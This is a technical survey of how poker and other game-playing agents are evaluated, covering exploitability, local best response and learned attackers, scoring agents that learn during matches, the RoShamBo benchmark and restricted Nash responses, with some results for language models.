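The group calculated the exploitability of seven agents from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with their developers' permission. The table shows these figures alongside the top three places in each event, as listed by Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (CPRG, 2010). All amounts are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand).

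| Agent | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper | Place in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (runoff entry) | 135 | −3 ± 2 | 3rd, instant runoff |
| Hyperborean (bankroll entry) | 141 | −1 ± 4 | 2nd, total bankroll |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 | 2nd, instant runoff |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – | 1st, instant runoff |
| GS6 | 318 | −37 ± 6 | – |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 | 1st, total bankroll |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 | – |

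Neither winner was the least exploitable. Rockhopper won the runoff, although a best response would have won more than twice as much from it as from the third-placed Hyperborean entry. PULPO, which was not designed to approximate an equilibrium, won the bankroll event with the second-highest exploitability of the seven agents. It never randomises, which makes it easier to exploit but helps it against weak opponents.

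An agent could also lose heavily to another with similar exploitability. Littlerock was only 22 mbb/hand more exploitable than PULPO but lost 125 mbb/hand to it, according to the longer results in Johanson's 2016 doctoral thesis. In 2012, exploitability and competition results agreed more closely. Slumbot won both limit events and was the least exploitable of the four agents tested, at 91 mbb/hand.

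Even 135 mbb/hand is more than 2.5 times what a professional hopes to win. For comparison, the worst possible opponent wins 750 mbb/hand from a player who always folds and 1,163 from one who always calls.

The calculation also revealed a fault that matches had not. Most of these teams solved a simplified version of the game and hoped the solution would work in the real one. When Johanson and colleagues ran their solving program for longer, the strategy kept improving in the simplified game. In real hold'em, its exploitability fell quickly at first, then slowly rose as the extra computing made the agent worse.

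### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

For no-limit hold'em, an exact calculation is infeasible even with these savings. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) proposed *local best response*, an attacker that needs little computation. It is given the agent's strategy but not its cards, and it looks only one action ahead.

The attacker tracks the probability of each hand the agent could hold and updates these probabilities after each action. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

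The attacker then estimates the value of each action, assuming that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. If nobody has bet yet in the round, a bet of b into a pot of P is worth

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + b) − (1 − w) × b]

where f is the probability that the agent folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if the agent calls. For example, with a pot of 10 big blinds, a bet of 10, a 60% chance of a fold and a 10% chance of winning after a call, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = +3.2 big blinds. If checking would win the pot 20% of the time, it is worth only 2, so the attacker bets.

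The attacker plays by the rules and never sees hidden cards, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Lisý and Bowling tested the attacker against two Hyperborean entries from earlier competitions and the agents that finished second and third in 2016. The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb/hand.

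| Actions open to the attacker | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes, in every round | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

The best attack on each agent won more than 3,000 mbb/hand, over four times the 750 that the agent would have lost by folding every hand. In the competition, Slumbot had lost only 12 mbb/hand to the winner, Baby Tartanian8.

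### Why strong agents were so exposed

All four agents used strategies computed for a simplified game, which puts similar hands into groups and allows only a few bet sizes. An agent plays every hand in a group the same way, even if some are much stronger than others. If it calls a large bet with one hand in the group, it also calls with the weakest. The attacker works with the exact cards and can choose its bets to exploit this.

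The "translation" of an unfamiliar bet size into the nearest one that the agent knows, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives as the cause, can't be the main cause here. Pot-sized and all-in bets were almost always part of the agents' simplified games, so these bets needed little translation, yet an attacker using only these sizes still won between 2,597 and 4,040 mbb/hand.

Lisý and Bowling also tested another agent, Full Cards, which distinguishes every hand but whose strategy includes only pot-sized and all-in bets. Its main problem was translation. An attacker that could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds won 2,403 mbb/hand against it.

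These faults did little harm in the competition because the leading entrants were similar. They had computed their strategies in advance, used small sets of bets and did not search for errors in their opponents' strategies. Their close results against each other showed that they were about equally good at beating agents of this kind. They also had no copies of each other's strategies, and the attacker needs a copy of an agent's strategy to work out which cards the agent is likely to hold.

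### Attackers that learn

Local best response can greatly underestimate an agent's weakness. When it could use only the bets that Full Cards was designed to handle, it lost 536 mbb/hand, although an exact best response with the same bets would have won 90. Against an agent that always calls, it won nothing when limited to folding and calling, while a best response would win about 50 big blinds per hand. With 56 bet sizes in every round, it won only 619 mbb/hand from Hyperborean 2013, far less than with fewer options, because it bet too early and made the agent fold before the pot had grown.

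An attacker can instead learn how to beat the agent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) freezes the agent's strategy and trains a neural network, combined with a search through possible hands, to play against it. This attacker won 99% of the maximum possible amount against a hold'em agent that acts at random, compared with 65% for local best response. Against an agent that always calls, it won only 69%, while local best response won 99%. A tester should therefore run both attackers and report the larger result.

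Learned attackers can fail as well. Timbers and colleagues trained one against their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. In chess, the attacker beat an early version but never learned to beat later ones. The researchers think this was because the attacker never won by chance at the start, so it had nothing to learn from. The chess agent was still beatable, since it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. In Go, the attacker learned to beat a strong agent by steering it into positions whose final score the agent misjudged.

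A failed attack shows only that this attacker, with this much training, found no weakness. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained attackers against Solly, their agent for Liar's Poker, a bidding game about hidden digits. In the three-player game, the attackers won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly and 0.25 from later ones. A larger network did no better, but the researchers still call the result a lower bound, because a better attacker might win more.

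### Attacking language models

A language model's exploitability in Kuhn poker is easy to calculate, because a player faces only a dozen decisions across both seats. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on Kuhn poker and four other small games. They did not calculate exploitability, but one of their results sets a minimum for OLMo-2-13B's in Kuhn poker. When that model always gave its most likely reply, its choice never depended on its card. Any agent that ignores its card loses at least 1/3 of a chip per hand to a best response, more than the timid agent loses.

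This applies only to the model with that prompt and those settings. With an earlier prompt, OLMo ignored its card in at most 37% of its decisions against any opponent, while Mistral-Nemo always ignored its card. The newer prompt reversed the two models' results. Raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, also made the models less rigid across the five games.

Kingston and colleagues measured how far the models' choices were from one equilibrium strategy, and they warn that this distance does not measure lost value. In Kuhn poker, for example, an equilibrium player who acts first may bluff with the jack from never to a third of the time, as long as it bets the king three times as often. Two players at opposite ends of that range differ a lot, but neither can be exploited.

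In full hold'em, the main obstacle is the number of queries. Local best response requires the agent's probability of folding each of up to 1,326 hands, for every bet size tested. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting took more than seven minutes a hand in the GTO Wizard benchmark, so attacking it for one hand with a single bet size could take about a week if the queries ran one after another. A learned attacker that needed a million hands would take over 14 years. A million hands against GPT-5.4 Nano would cost only about $650, so the cheapest models are realistic targets.

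Learned attacks on language models have worked outside poker. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a small Qwen model against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a bargaining game. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain at the larger one's expense. A similar attack worked on GPT-5 Nano. The attacker failed to exploit an agent trained with the paper's own method and learned to cooperate with it instead. The paper concludes that such an attacker "cannot exploit" the method, which is too strong a claim to base on a failed attack.

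Researchers also use exploitability to judge what language models design. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) had language models choose how to group hands in two no-limit endgames small enough to score. The resulting strategies were up to 62% less exploitable than those based on a standard measure of hand strength. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used exact exploitability because testing against fixed opponents can reward "brittle agents".

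### Is exploitability a good score?

Exploitability's main advantage is that it does not depend on who else enters. Extra copies of Teddy could have changed the winner of the 2006 competition, but they would not have changed any agent's exploitability. The scores are also comparable across years. The lowest score among the tested entrants fell from 135 mbb/hand in 2010 to 91 in 2012. In 2015 the Alberta group brought exploitability below 1 mbb/hand with Cepheus, a program that took more than 900 years of processor time to compute, and declared heads-up limit hold'em essentially solved.

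Exploitability doesn't measure how much an agent wins from weak players. When Timbers and colleagues had a near-equilibrium agent play Leduc poker against a badly trained one, the near-equilibrium agent won only 30% of what a best response would have won. A tester who cares about profit can report win rates as well as exploitability.

Ranking agents by exploitability is harder to defend when they are far from equilibrium. A best response wins far more from Slumbot than from an agent that always folds, so exploitability ranks the folding agent higher, although Slumbot would easily beat it. Timbers and colleagues give a similar example from chess, where an agent that loses only to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. In Go, their attacker took much longer to succeed when the agent had more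 time to search.

Exploitability is most useful when it is close to zero, because it limits how much the agent can lose to any opponent. An agent exploitable for 1 mbb/hand can't lose more than that on average, even to opponents that nobody has built yet.

Few real opponents know an agent's whole strategy. Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008, although a best response to any one of its five component strategies would have won 227 to 264 mbb/hand against it. Exploitability therefore predicts the result of a single match poorly. An agent such as Slumbot is at greater risk of being exploited because anyone can study it over the internet.

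Testers often can't get the strategy either. Lisý and Bowling could not test Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 winner, because its developers were unable to help before the deadline. GTO Wizard AI is closed to outsiders. Matches alone are sometimes enough to train an attacker, as they were against Solly, but training takes a great many matches and gives only a lower bound on the agent's worst-case loss.

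With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the agent. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one chip. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But if two of them happen to always choose heads, the third, still playing the equilibrium strategy, loses two chips half the time, an average of one chip per round.

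Researchers can still measure how much each player would gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages this gain over the players, while *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes the largest. A score of zero means the strategies form an equilibrium, but any one of them may not be safe against other opponents.

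An adaptive agent is difficult to score even with two players, because its strategy depends on earlier hands. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent for Kuhn and Leduc poker that can play with or without the record of its session. Its strategy is fixed without the record, so a tester could calculate a single exploitability for it, but that figure could change after every hand when the agent uses the record.

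A tester can take a snapshot of the agent's strategy and calculate the best response to it. But the real agent might change its play before an opponent could take advantage, or an opponent might teach it bad habits and then exploit them. In principle, the tester could account for this by treating the whole match as one long game and calculating a best response to the agent in that game. A single hand of Kuhn poker can go only 30 ways, counting the cards and the betting, but ten hands in a row can go about 6 × 10^14 ways, more than the number of decision points in heads-up limit hold'em. The tester could avoid this calculation by training an attacker in whole matches against the live agent, resetting the agent before each match.

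## Reading the results of an agent that learns during the test

An adaptive agent with its memory switched on can learn over a whole match, but the usual formulas for interpreting its score assume that nobody learns. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that a fixed agent plays a fixed opponent in independent hands. Every hand then has the same expected result, μ, and the order of the hands doesn't matter. They relied on this when they shuffled the hands of each of their 15 runs 200 times to estimate how early a tester could have stopped.

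Shuffling a learning agent's hands would destroy the most interesting part of the result. Its expected winnings in hand t, written μₜ, depend on what happened in earlier hands. The average over n hands therefore estimates

(μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ) ÷ n

and this can change with n. Luck corrections still work, because DIVAT and AIVAT treat each hand separately, although for AIVAT the tester has to record the agent's probabilities as they stood at the time. A correction makes the average more precise, but it doesn't reveal what the average would have been in a longer match.

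### The verdict depends on when the match ends

An agent might lose 0.05 small bets per hand (sb/hand) for its first 10,000 hands, while it learns how its opponent plays, and win 0.05 sb/hand from then on. Its expected average after n hands, for n above 10,000, is 0.05 − 1,000/n sb/hand. The standard errors in the table assume luck-corrected scores with a standard deviation of 2 small bets, roughly what DIVAT achieves.

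| Hands played | Average so far (sb/hand) | Standard error | Average over the last 10,000 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.05 | 0.020 | −0.05 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.014 | +0.05 |
| 40,000 | +0.025 | 0.010 | +0.05 |
| 100,000 | +0.04 | 0.006 | +0.05 |

A tester who stops after 10,000 hands would typically report a significant loss, and one who stops after 40,000 would report a significant win. Both results are correct for the match played. The −0.05 is the relevant figure for someone who expects to meet this opponent for only 5,000 hands, while someone planning a million hands can expect an average of 0.049.

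A confidence sequence, which lets a tester check the score after every hand, does not solve this problem because it assumes a constant win rate. Stopping as soon as the result is significant could end the match while the agent is still losing money as it learns. It is safer to choose the match length and a final stretch of hands in advance, then report the length, the average win rate over the whole match, and the win rate over the final stretch.

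The results of real learning agents depend on match length in the same way. Schauenberg (2006), in *Opponent Modelling and Search in Poker*, tested BRPlayer, a close relative of the adaptive program Vexbot, against two other Alberta programs. BRPlayer started every match with no memory of earlier ones. The table gives its average winnings in sb/hand at different points in the same matches.

| Opponent and hands played | Match 1 | Match 2 | Match 3 |
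|---|---|---|---|
| Poki, 5,000 | +0.509 | +0.623 | +0.401 |
| Poki, 40,000 | +0.776 | +0.868 | +0.585 |
| PsOpti4, 5,000 | −0.197 | −0.039 | −0.080 |
| PsOpti4, 50,000 | −0.034 | −0.039 | +0.017 |
| PsOpti4, 500,000 | +0.022 | +0.043 | +0.075 |

Against Poki, which has serious weaknesses in heads-up play, BRPlayer seemed to start winning after about 500 hands. Its average still rose from 0.51 at hand 5,000 to 0.74 at hand 40,000. Against PsOpti4, which plays close to equilibrium, BRPlayer was behind in all three matches after 5,000 hands and ahead in all three after 500,000.

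### Why one long match is not enough

The three final results against PsOpti4 also differ by more than luck with the cards would easily produce. If the standard deviation of winnings is about 5.6 small bets per hand, as it was when Vexbot played PsOpti4, the difference between two matches of 500,000 hands has a standard error of 0.011 small bets per hand. The best and worst matches were 0.053 apart, almost five times that, so BRPlayer had apparently learned different ways of playing.

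Billings describes how a few unusual hands can drastically change the way Vexbot plays. The program keeps separate records for each sequence of bets, and 6,561 sequences end in a showdown for each player, so early in a match most of them have come up rarely or never. Vexbot combines similar sequences to learn faster, but this doesn't fully prevent the drastic changes.

Some of these early errors are also hard to correct. If a few hands lead Vexbot to underestimate how often its opponent bluffs, it may fold all its borderline hands and so never see the showdowns that would correct the estimate. Billings calls this a "folding trap". Luck in the first few hundred hands can affect the agent's play long afterwards, and subtracting that luck from the score does not undo what the agent learned from it.

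A tester therefore needs several complete matches and should treat each match as one observation. BRPlayer's averages in three matches against PsOpti4 have a mean of 0.047. Their spread gives a standard error of 0.015, more than three times the 0.005 obtained by treating all 1.5 million hands as independent. Even the 0.015 is a rough estimate, because three matches are very few to estimate a spread from.

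### Why duplicate matches help less

Duplicate matches replay the same deals with the seats switched, so both sides get the same cards. This is enough for comparing static agents, but a learner also gets information from its cards, and that information changes when it switches seats. In one match, its cards may take it to several showdowns where the opponent turns out to be bluffing, and it learns that the opponent bluffs often. In the replay, it holds the opponent's old cards, sees different hands at showdown and may conclude that the opponent rarely bluffs. If so, it will play the rest of each match with a different strategy.

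Vexbot's play varied extremely from run to run. Billings writes that it could be anything from "wildly aggressive and over-optimistic" to "passive and sullen", and that nobody could predict which version would appear. Against PsOpti4 it sometimes found a very effective strategy within a few thousand hands, but in one long match it took tens of thousands to find a weaker one.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note a milder form of the problem in Game Arena. Because the models can read the earlier hands in each 100-hand block, they form different views of each other in the two blocks and then bet differently, even though the deals are the same. Exchanging seats still removes some luck, especially near the start of a block, and it requires no extra hands if the models were going to play both blocks anyway.

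### What a reset does

The 2006 competition reset every program after each match of 1,000 hands, erasing what it had learned, so learning in one duplicate pair could not affect the next. The spread of results across the 20 pairs between two programs therefore gives a valid standard error, even if the programs learn within a match.

But this design measures only how well an agent plays in its first 1,000 hands against a new opponent. The learner in the example above would have averaged −0.05 sb/hand over the 40 matches, compared with +0.025 sb/hand in one uninterrupted match of 40,000 hands. BRPlayer could have profited from its learning against Poki under the 2006 rules, but probably not against PsOpti4.

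This hardly mattered in 2006 because the entrants used very little learning, as Littman and Zinkevich note. They also give this as the reason the results of the duplicate pairs followed a normal distribution. A field of learners might have produced a different pattern, with agents finding their opponents' weaknesses in some matches but not in others.

Game Arena resets its models ten times as often as the 2006 competition did, but to speed up learning it shows them both players' cards after every hand, even when someone folds. A block of 100 hands is therefore a better test of learning than it would be at an ordinary table. For its confidence intervals, the team resampled whole blocks instead of single hands, which keeps together hands that influenced each other. Each model played 1,800 blocks, which is plenty for resampling.

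### Tests that keep the memory

*Poker Arena* lets a language model rewrite its own notes after each hand of a 20-hand tournament and carry a separate memory from one tournament to the next. This gives slow learners more time to adapt, but it also means that the 50 tournaments are not independent. If a model records a false belief about an opponent in the third tournament, that belief may affect its play in every later one. The whole series would have to be repeated, starting from empty notes, to show how much the results depend on such accidents.

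A rising score within one of these tournaments would also be hard to interpret. The models start with $1,000, and the big blind rises from $10 to $100 over the 20 hands, so the starting stack is worth 100 big blinds at the beginning and 10 at the end. With 10 big blinds, good play mostly means going all-in or folding before the flop. A model that handles short stacks well would appear to improve even if it had learned nothing.

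The best control for this is the same agent without its memory. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same sequence of tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh every time. The *gain* on task t is

gₜ = (score with memory) − (score without memory)

How hard a task is for the system affects both scores, so the difference between them isolates the effect of experience. One of the benchmark's six domains is poker against opponents whose strategies a system could learn. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given its full history, had the highest average gain across the six domains, but in poker its two curves overlapped and the gain was minimal. The benchmark's task sequences are only tens of instances long, so a small improvement at poker would have been hard to detect.

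Schauenberg had made a similar comparison in 2006. Over the first 50,000 hands of the three matches against PsOpti4, BRPlayer would have lost 0.087, 0.073 and 0.076 sb/hand if it had kept its starting assumptions throughout. With learning, it scored −0.034, −0.039 and +0.017. Learning had improved its results by about 0.06 sb/hand on average, though it was still losing two of the matches. A tester looking only at the win rates could easily have concluded that the learning didn't work.

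A change in how an agent plays is weaker evidence of learning than a gain in winnings. *Readable Minds* (2026) compared language-model players with and without a memory file. Between the earlier and later parts of a session, the players with memory changed their play about twice as much as those without. Some change is expected even without memory, because different cards call for different actions, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Of 56 descriptions of opponents in the players' notes, 55% had the direction right, about what guessing would achieve.

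### Learning curves

A learning curve plots an agent's total winnings against the number of hands played. Its slope at any point is the current win rate, so a curve that bends upwards suggests learning, but luck can produce the same bend. In limit hold'em, a win rate calculated from ordinary winnings over 10,000 hands has a standard error of about 0.056 sb/hand, which is more than a good professional's edge.

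Billings therefore drew the curves with DIVAT scores. In a match of 300,000 hands between Vexbot and the static PsOpti4, the DIVAT correction cut the standard deviation from 5.6 to 2.7 small bets per hand (sb/hand). Vexbot's actual winnings were 0.012 sb/hand, only 1.2 standard errors above zero, but its corrected win rate was 0.031 sb/hand, more than six standard errors above zero.

Vexbot's breakthrough also appears at different points on the two curves. The corrected curve turns upwards after about 80,000 hands, but the money curve does not start to climb at the same rate until about 130,000. Billings's figures imply that at 130,000 hands Vexbot was about 1,700 small bets down in money and about 2,400 ahead on the corrected score. A tester who had stopped the match there and looked only at the money would have seen a losing program, although it had learned to win about 50,000 hands earlier.

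Even the corrected curve can mislead if read too closely. Billings estimates that Vexbot won about 0.05 sb/hand in the middle of the match and 0.033 over the last 90,000 hands, and suggests that it had slipped into a less effective strategy. But the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, and he chose the dividing point after seeing the curve, which makes a difference easier to find. Elsewhere in the same analysis, he removes the first 130,000 hands to illustrate Vexbot's later win rate, and admits that selecting endpoints is a "statistical crime".

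In a smaller example from 2003, PsOpti1, an earlier static program, played a world-class human player known online as "thecount". Over about 7,000 hands, thecount won 0.048 sb/hand in money, but the corrected figure was 0.011.

Thecount began very aggressively, a style that intimidates most people, but PsOpti1 kept calling with fairly weak hands and caught many of his bluffs. The DIVAT-corrected curve puts PsOpti1 slightly ahead in this phase. Thecount then had a long winning streak, although according to DIVAT he was only about breaking even. Shortly before hand 3,000 he lost heavily, almost entirely through bad luck. He stopped playing, reconsidered his approach and returned with a more conservative style. He kept losing for a while because of bad cards, but his corrected results improved.

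Billings reads the upward bend of the corrected curve as a sign that thecount was learning, and the player's own comments about his early style support that. The curve alone is weak evidence, because each half of the match has a standard error of about 0.036 sb/hand, so his win rate would have had to rise by about 0.1 between the halves for the change to be significant. The overall edge of 0.011 is less than half a standard error, so the match doesn't establish who was the better player either. The match also shows how luck can influence learning in people, since a run of bad cards led thecount to change his style.

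### Playing frozen snapshots

If the learner is a program, a tester can measure its progress much more precisely by saving copies of its strategy during the match. Each copy, or snapshot, is static, so the tester can play it against the same fixed opponent for enough hands to separate the strategy's strength at that point from luck in the original match. Martin Müller, a colleague at Alberta, suggested this to Billings as a way to check whether Vexbot really had got worse late in its match.

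Schauenberg tested BRPlayer, an agent that learns as it plays, in Leduc poker, a six-card game in which a computer can calculate a strategy's expected winnings exactly. BRPlayer played 20 matches of 4 million hands against each of three static opponents, and he took a snapshot of it every 25,000 hands. Against an equilibrium strategy, where the best possible result is to break even, the first snapshot lost an average of 0.157 bets per hand over the two seats, and the last lost less than 0.001.

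The snapshots also showed that BRPlayer sometimes got worse before it got better. Against a player that always calls, its starting assumptions already produced the best response. BRPlayer dropped those assumptions after its first observation, and it needed 200,000 hands of data to play as well again. Against a player that always raises, which leads to more decisions, it needed 1.8 million hands to return to its starting level.

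A snapshot's score differs from what the agent was earning at the time. During the matches, BRPlayer tried an action other than the apparent best one in about 10% of its decisions, to learn more about its opponent. Schauenberg's snapshots contain only the action that looked best, so their scores measure what the agent had learned but leave out the money it gave up to learn it. Anyone who wants to know how much money the agent will make also needs the live score.

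In full hold'em the tester has to have the snapshots play hands instead of calculating the result. With DIVAT, each of two snapshots would have to play about 400,000 hands for the tester to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.05 to 0.033 sb/hand. Since snapshots don't learn, duplicate matches work properly again, and dealing the same cards to every snapshot would reduce the number of hands needed. For a language model that learns by keeping notes, a snapshot is a copy of the notes, which the tester restores before every hand.

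The opponent program also has to stay exactly the same. In three earlier matches of 40,000 hands, BRPlayer had beaten PsOpti4 by an average of 0.165 sb/hand. After the Alberta group fixed a bug in PsOpti4, BRPlayer lost by 0.009 sb/hand, apparently because much of what it had learned was how to exploit the bug.

### When both sides learn

Against a static opponent, any lasting change in the learner's expected winnings comes from the learner. If the opponent also learns, a falling win rate may only mean that the opponent is catching up, and the score can stay level while both players change a lot. Rock-paper-scissors shows how much strategies can change while the score stays at zero. In each row of the table, players A and B both begin by always playing rock.

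| What both players do later | Score throughout | A's later strategy against B's first one | Exploitability of A's later strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep playing rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch to always paper | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Switch to choosing at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two agents playing rock-paper-scissors both start by always choosing rock. If both switch to paper at the same time, each has learned to beat the other's old strategy, but neither has become harder to beat. If both switch to choosing at random, neither does better against the other's old strategy, but neither can be exploited any more. The expected match score is even in both cases, so to tell them apart, a tester has to play late snapshots of each agent against early snapshots of the other and also measure exploitability, or at least bring in outside opponents.

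Game Arena faces this problem in every match, since both models can read the history. Because the game is zero-sum, the ten models' average win rate is zero in both the first and the hundredth hand of a block, however much they have learned. The scores can show only that one model either learned more useful things than another or started out stronger. Playing the same pair with the history hidden from one model, then from the other, would help separate these two explanations.

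A learning opponent also changes what counts as good play. Billings points out that a strong player may choose not to exploit a mistake fully, because heavy losses would prompt the opponent to correct it. Suppose one agent wins 0.20 sb/hand for 1,000 hands before its opponent adjusts and the profit stops, while another wins 0.05 sb/hand for 10,000 hands without alerting its opponent. The first agent wins four times as much in a 1,000-hand match, but over 10,000 hands it wins 200 small bets and the second wins 500.

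## Testing how well an agent adapts to different opponents

An agent that adapts well learns to exploit an opponent quickly and also notices when the opponent changes strategy. In 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses rock 25% of the time, paper 60% and scissors 15%, the best reply is always scissors, which earns an average of 0.35 points a round. One agent may find it in 20 rounds and another in 200. If the opponent switches to always rock at round 501, scissors loses a point every round, so an agent that takes 100 rounds to notice loses 100 points, about as much as it had earned in 286 rounds of playing scissors. The opponent may have favoured paper early on to set this up.

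A test of adaptation therefore has to measure separately how much an agent earns from a known fault in an opponent's play, how fast it discovers the fault, how it responds when the opponent changes, and how much it loses while it is learning or being deceived. A poker match total combines all of these with the profit from sound general play, which an agent can earn without learning anything about its opponent.

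### The RoShamBo competition

The best programs in the International RoShamBo Programming Competition won by exploiting predictable entrants, while uniform random play finished only mid-table. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes the two editions that Billings ran in the early 2000s. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and a program had one second to play all of them. It could see every earlier round of the match but not the opponent's name.

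Billings told entrants in advance that some opponents would be weak. One always played rock, one rotated through the three choices in order, and one took its moves from the digits of pi.

Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first edition. It predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, such as counting past moves or finding an earlier stretch of the match that resembles the latest rounds. If a prediction is rock, the obvious reply is paper, but an opponent who expects paper will play scissors, so rock might be better. If the opponent expects that too, the right reply is scissors. Iocaine Powder builds six such replies from each prediction and plays by whichever rule would have won most so far. Greenberg, by Andrzej Nagorko, won the second edition by adding more predictors to this design.

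Rock-paper-scissors is a good test of adaptation because general skill doesn't help. Random play scores zero on average against any opponent, and each of the three constant strategies loses an average of more than 600 points a match against this field. A program that scores well above zero across the field must be responding to what its opponents do.

### Turning old entrants into a benchmark

Lanctot and colleagues collected 43 programs from the competition as a standard set of opponents. An agent's *population return* is its average score over a 1,000-round match against a program drawn at random from the 43. Its *within-population exploitability* is its average loss to the program that beats it by the most. The combined score is the return minus this loss.

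| Player | Population return | Largest average loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, a trained neural network | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| PhasenBott, an entrant | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000 | −1,610.2 |

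PhasenBott has the third-highest return of the 43 programs but only the seventh-highest combined score, because it loses more than 100 points a match to one opponent. Whether that loss matters as much as the return depends on which opponents the agent will face, and Lanctot and colleagues say that other uses might call for different weights in the combined score.

The figures in the loss column can be too high or too low. Nobody can beat uniform random play in the long run, so its 9.3 comes mostly from picking the worst of 43 noisy averages. For predictable players, the figure is often too low. When Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each program separately, the best of the eight won 420 points a match on average, compared with 316 for the best of the 43 programs. Greenberg's 3.7 means that no other entrant beat it by much, but an opponent built specifically to beat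 it might.

The return column has a different weakness, which is that PopRL was tested on the same 43 programs it trained against and may have learned to recognise them individually. To measure how well such learning carries over to new opponents, Lanctot and colleagues trained a similar network on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, using 50 different splits. It won 120 to 130 points a match from the unfamiliar programs, more than half of the roughly 220 it won when trained on all 43. PopRL's 258 should be compared with the 220, since PopRL also trained on the full set. A fair comparison with Iocaine Powder would use opponents that neither had met.

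Chinchilla had no training for this game. Lanctot and colleagues gave it the rules and the moves so far and had it predict the opponent's next move. Their code then played the move that beats the most likely prediction. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, would have placed fourth among the programs, while the smallest, with 400 million, had a combined score of −212.9. This is good evidence that the larger model was better at finding patterns in an opponent's play, but it doesn't show that the model would choose to exploit them, since the code selected every move.

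Many of the 43 programs adapt, so an agent's return also depends on how it handles opponents that change. But we can't tell from a single total for 1,000 rounds whether an agent learned slowly or learned fast and was then outwitted.

### Restricted Nash responses

During training, PopRL plays some matches against the 43 programs and others against a second learning copy of itself, which looks for weaknesses. The idea comes from a poker method that Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling published in 2007 in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. The method addresses the problem that best responses can lose heavily to opponents they were not designed for.

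Suppose the designer has a model τ of an opponent's strategy but doesn't fully trust it. The method imagines an opponent who has to play τ with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything. A *restricted Nash response* is an equilibrium strategy for this altered game. In heads-up poker it is the strategy σ with the highest value of

p × u(σ, τ) + (1 − p) × (the lowest value of u(σ, τ′) over all opposing strategies τ′)

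With p = 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy that doesn't depend on the model, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. The table gives the strategies for the rock-paper-scissors opponent who favours paper.

| Mixing parameter p | Restricted Nash response | Profit against this opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | Each choice a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
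| 0.56 to 0.89 | Paper a third of the time, scissors two thirds | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Above 0.89 | Always scissors | 0.35 | 1 |

Dropping rock and playing some paper earns 76% of the maximum profit at a third of the risk. Plotting profit against exploitability as p changes gives a curve. No strategy can earn more against the modelled opponent than a strategy on the curve without being more exploitable. The curve has only a few corners in rock-paper-scissors but many more points in poker, where it typically rises steeply at first, so an agent can earn much more by becoming slightly more exploitable.

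Johanson and his co-authors applied this to limit hold'em, using models they built from logged hands. The table shows results for strategies aimed at the static program PsOpti4, in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). CFR5 is a near-equilibrium program. The last column averages over eight opponents, including both programs.

| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Against CFR5 | Average over eight opponents |
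|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of PsOpti4 | +137 | −210 | −129 |
| Restricted Nash response | +85 | −23 | +43 |
| CFR5 | +36 | 0 | +56 |

The restricted Nash response kept 62% of the best response's profit from PsOpti4, and its loss to CFR5 was about a ninth of the best response's loss. CFR5 also serves as a control for general play. It played soundly and won 36 mbb/hand from PsOpti4 without knowing anything about it, so about 49 of the restricted Nash response's 85 mbb/hand came from its model of PsOpti4.

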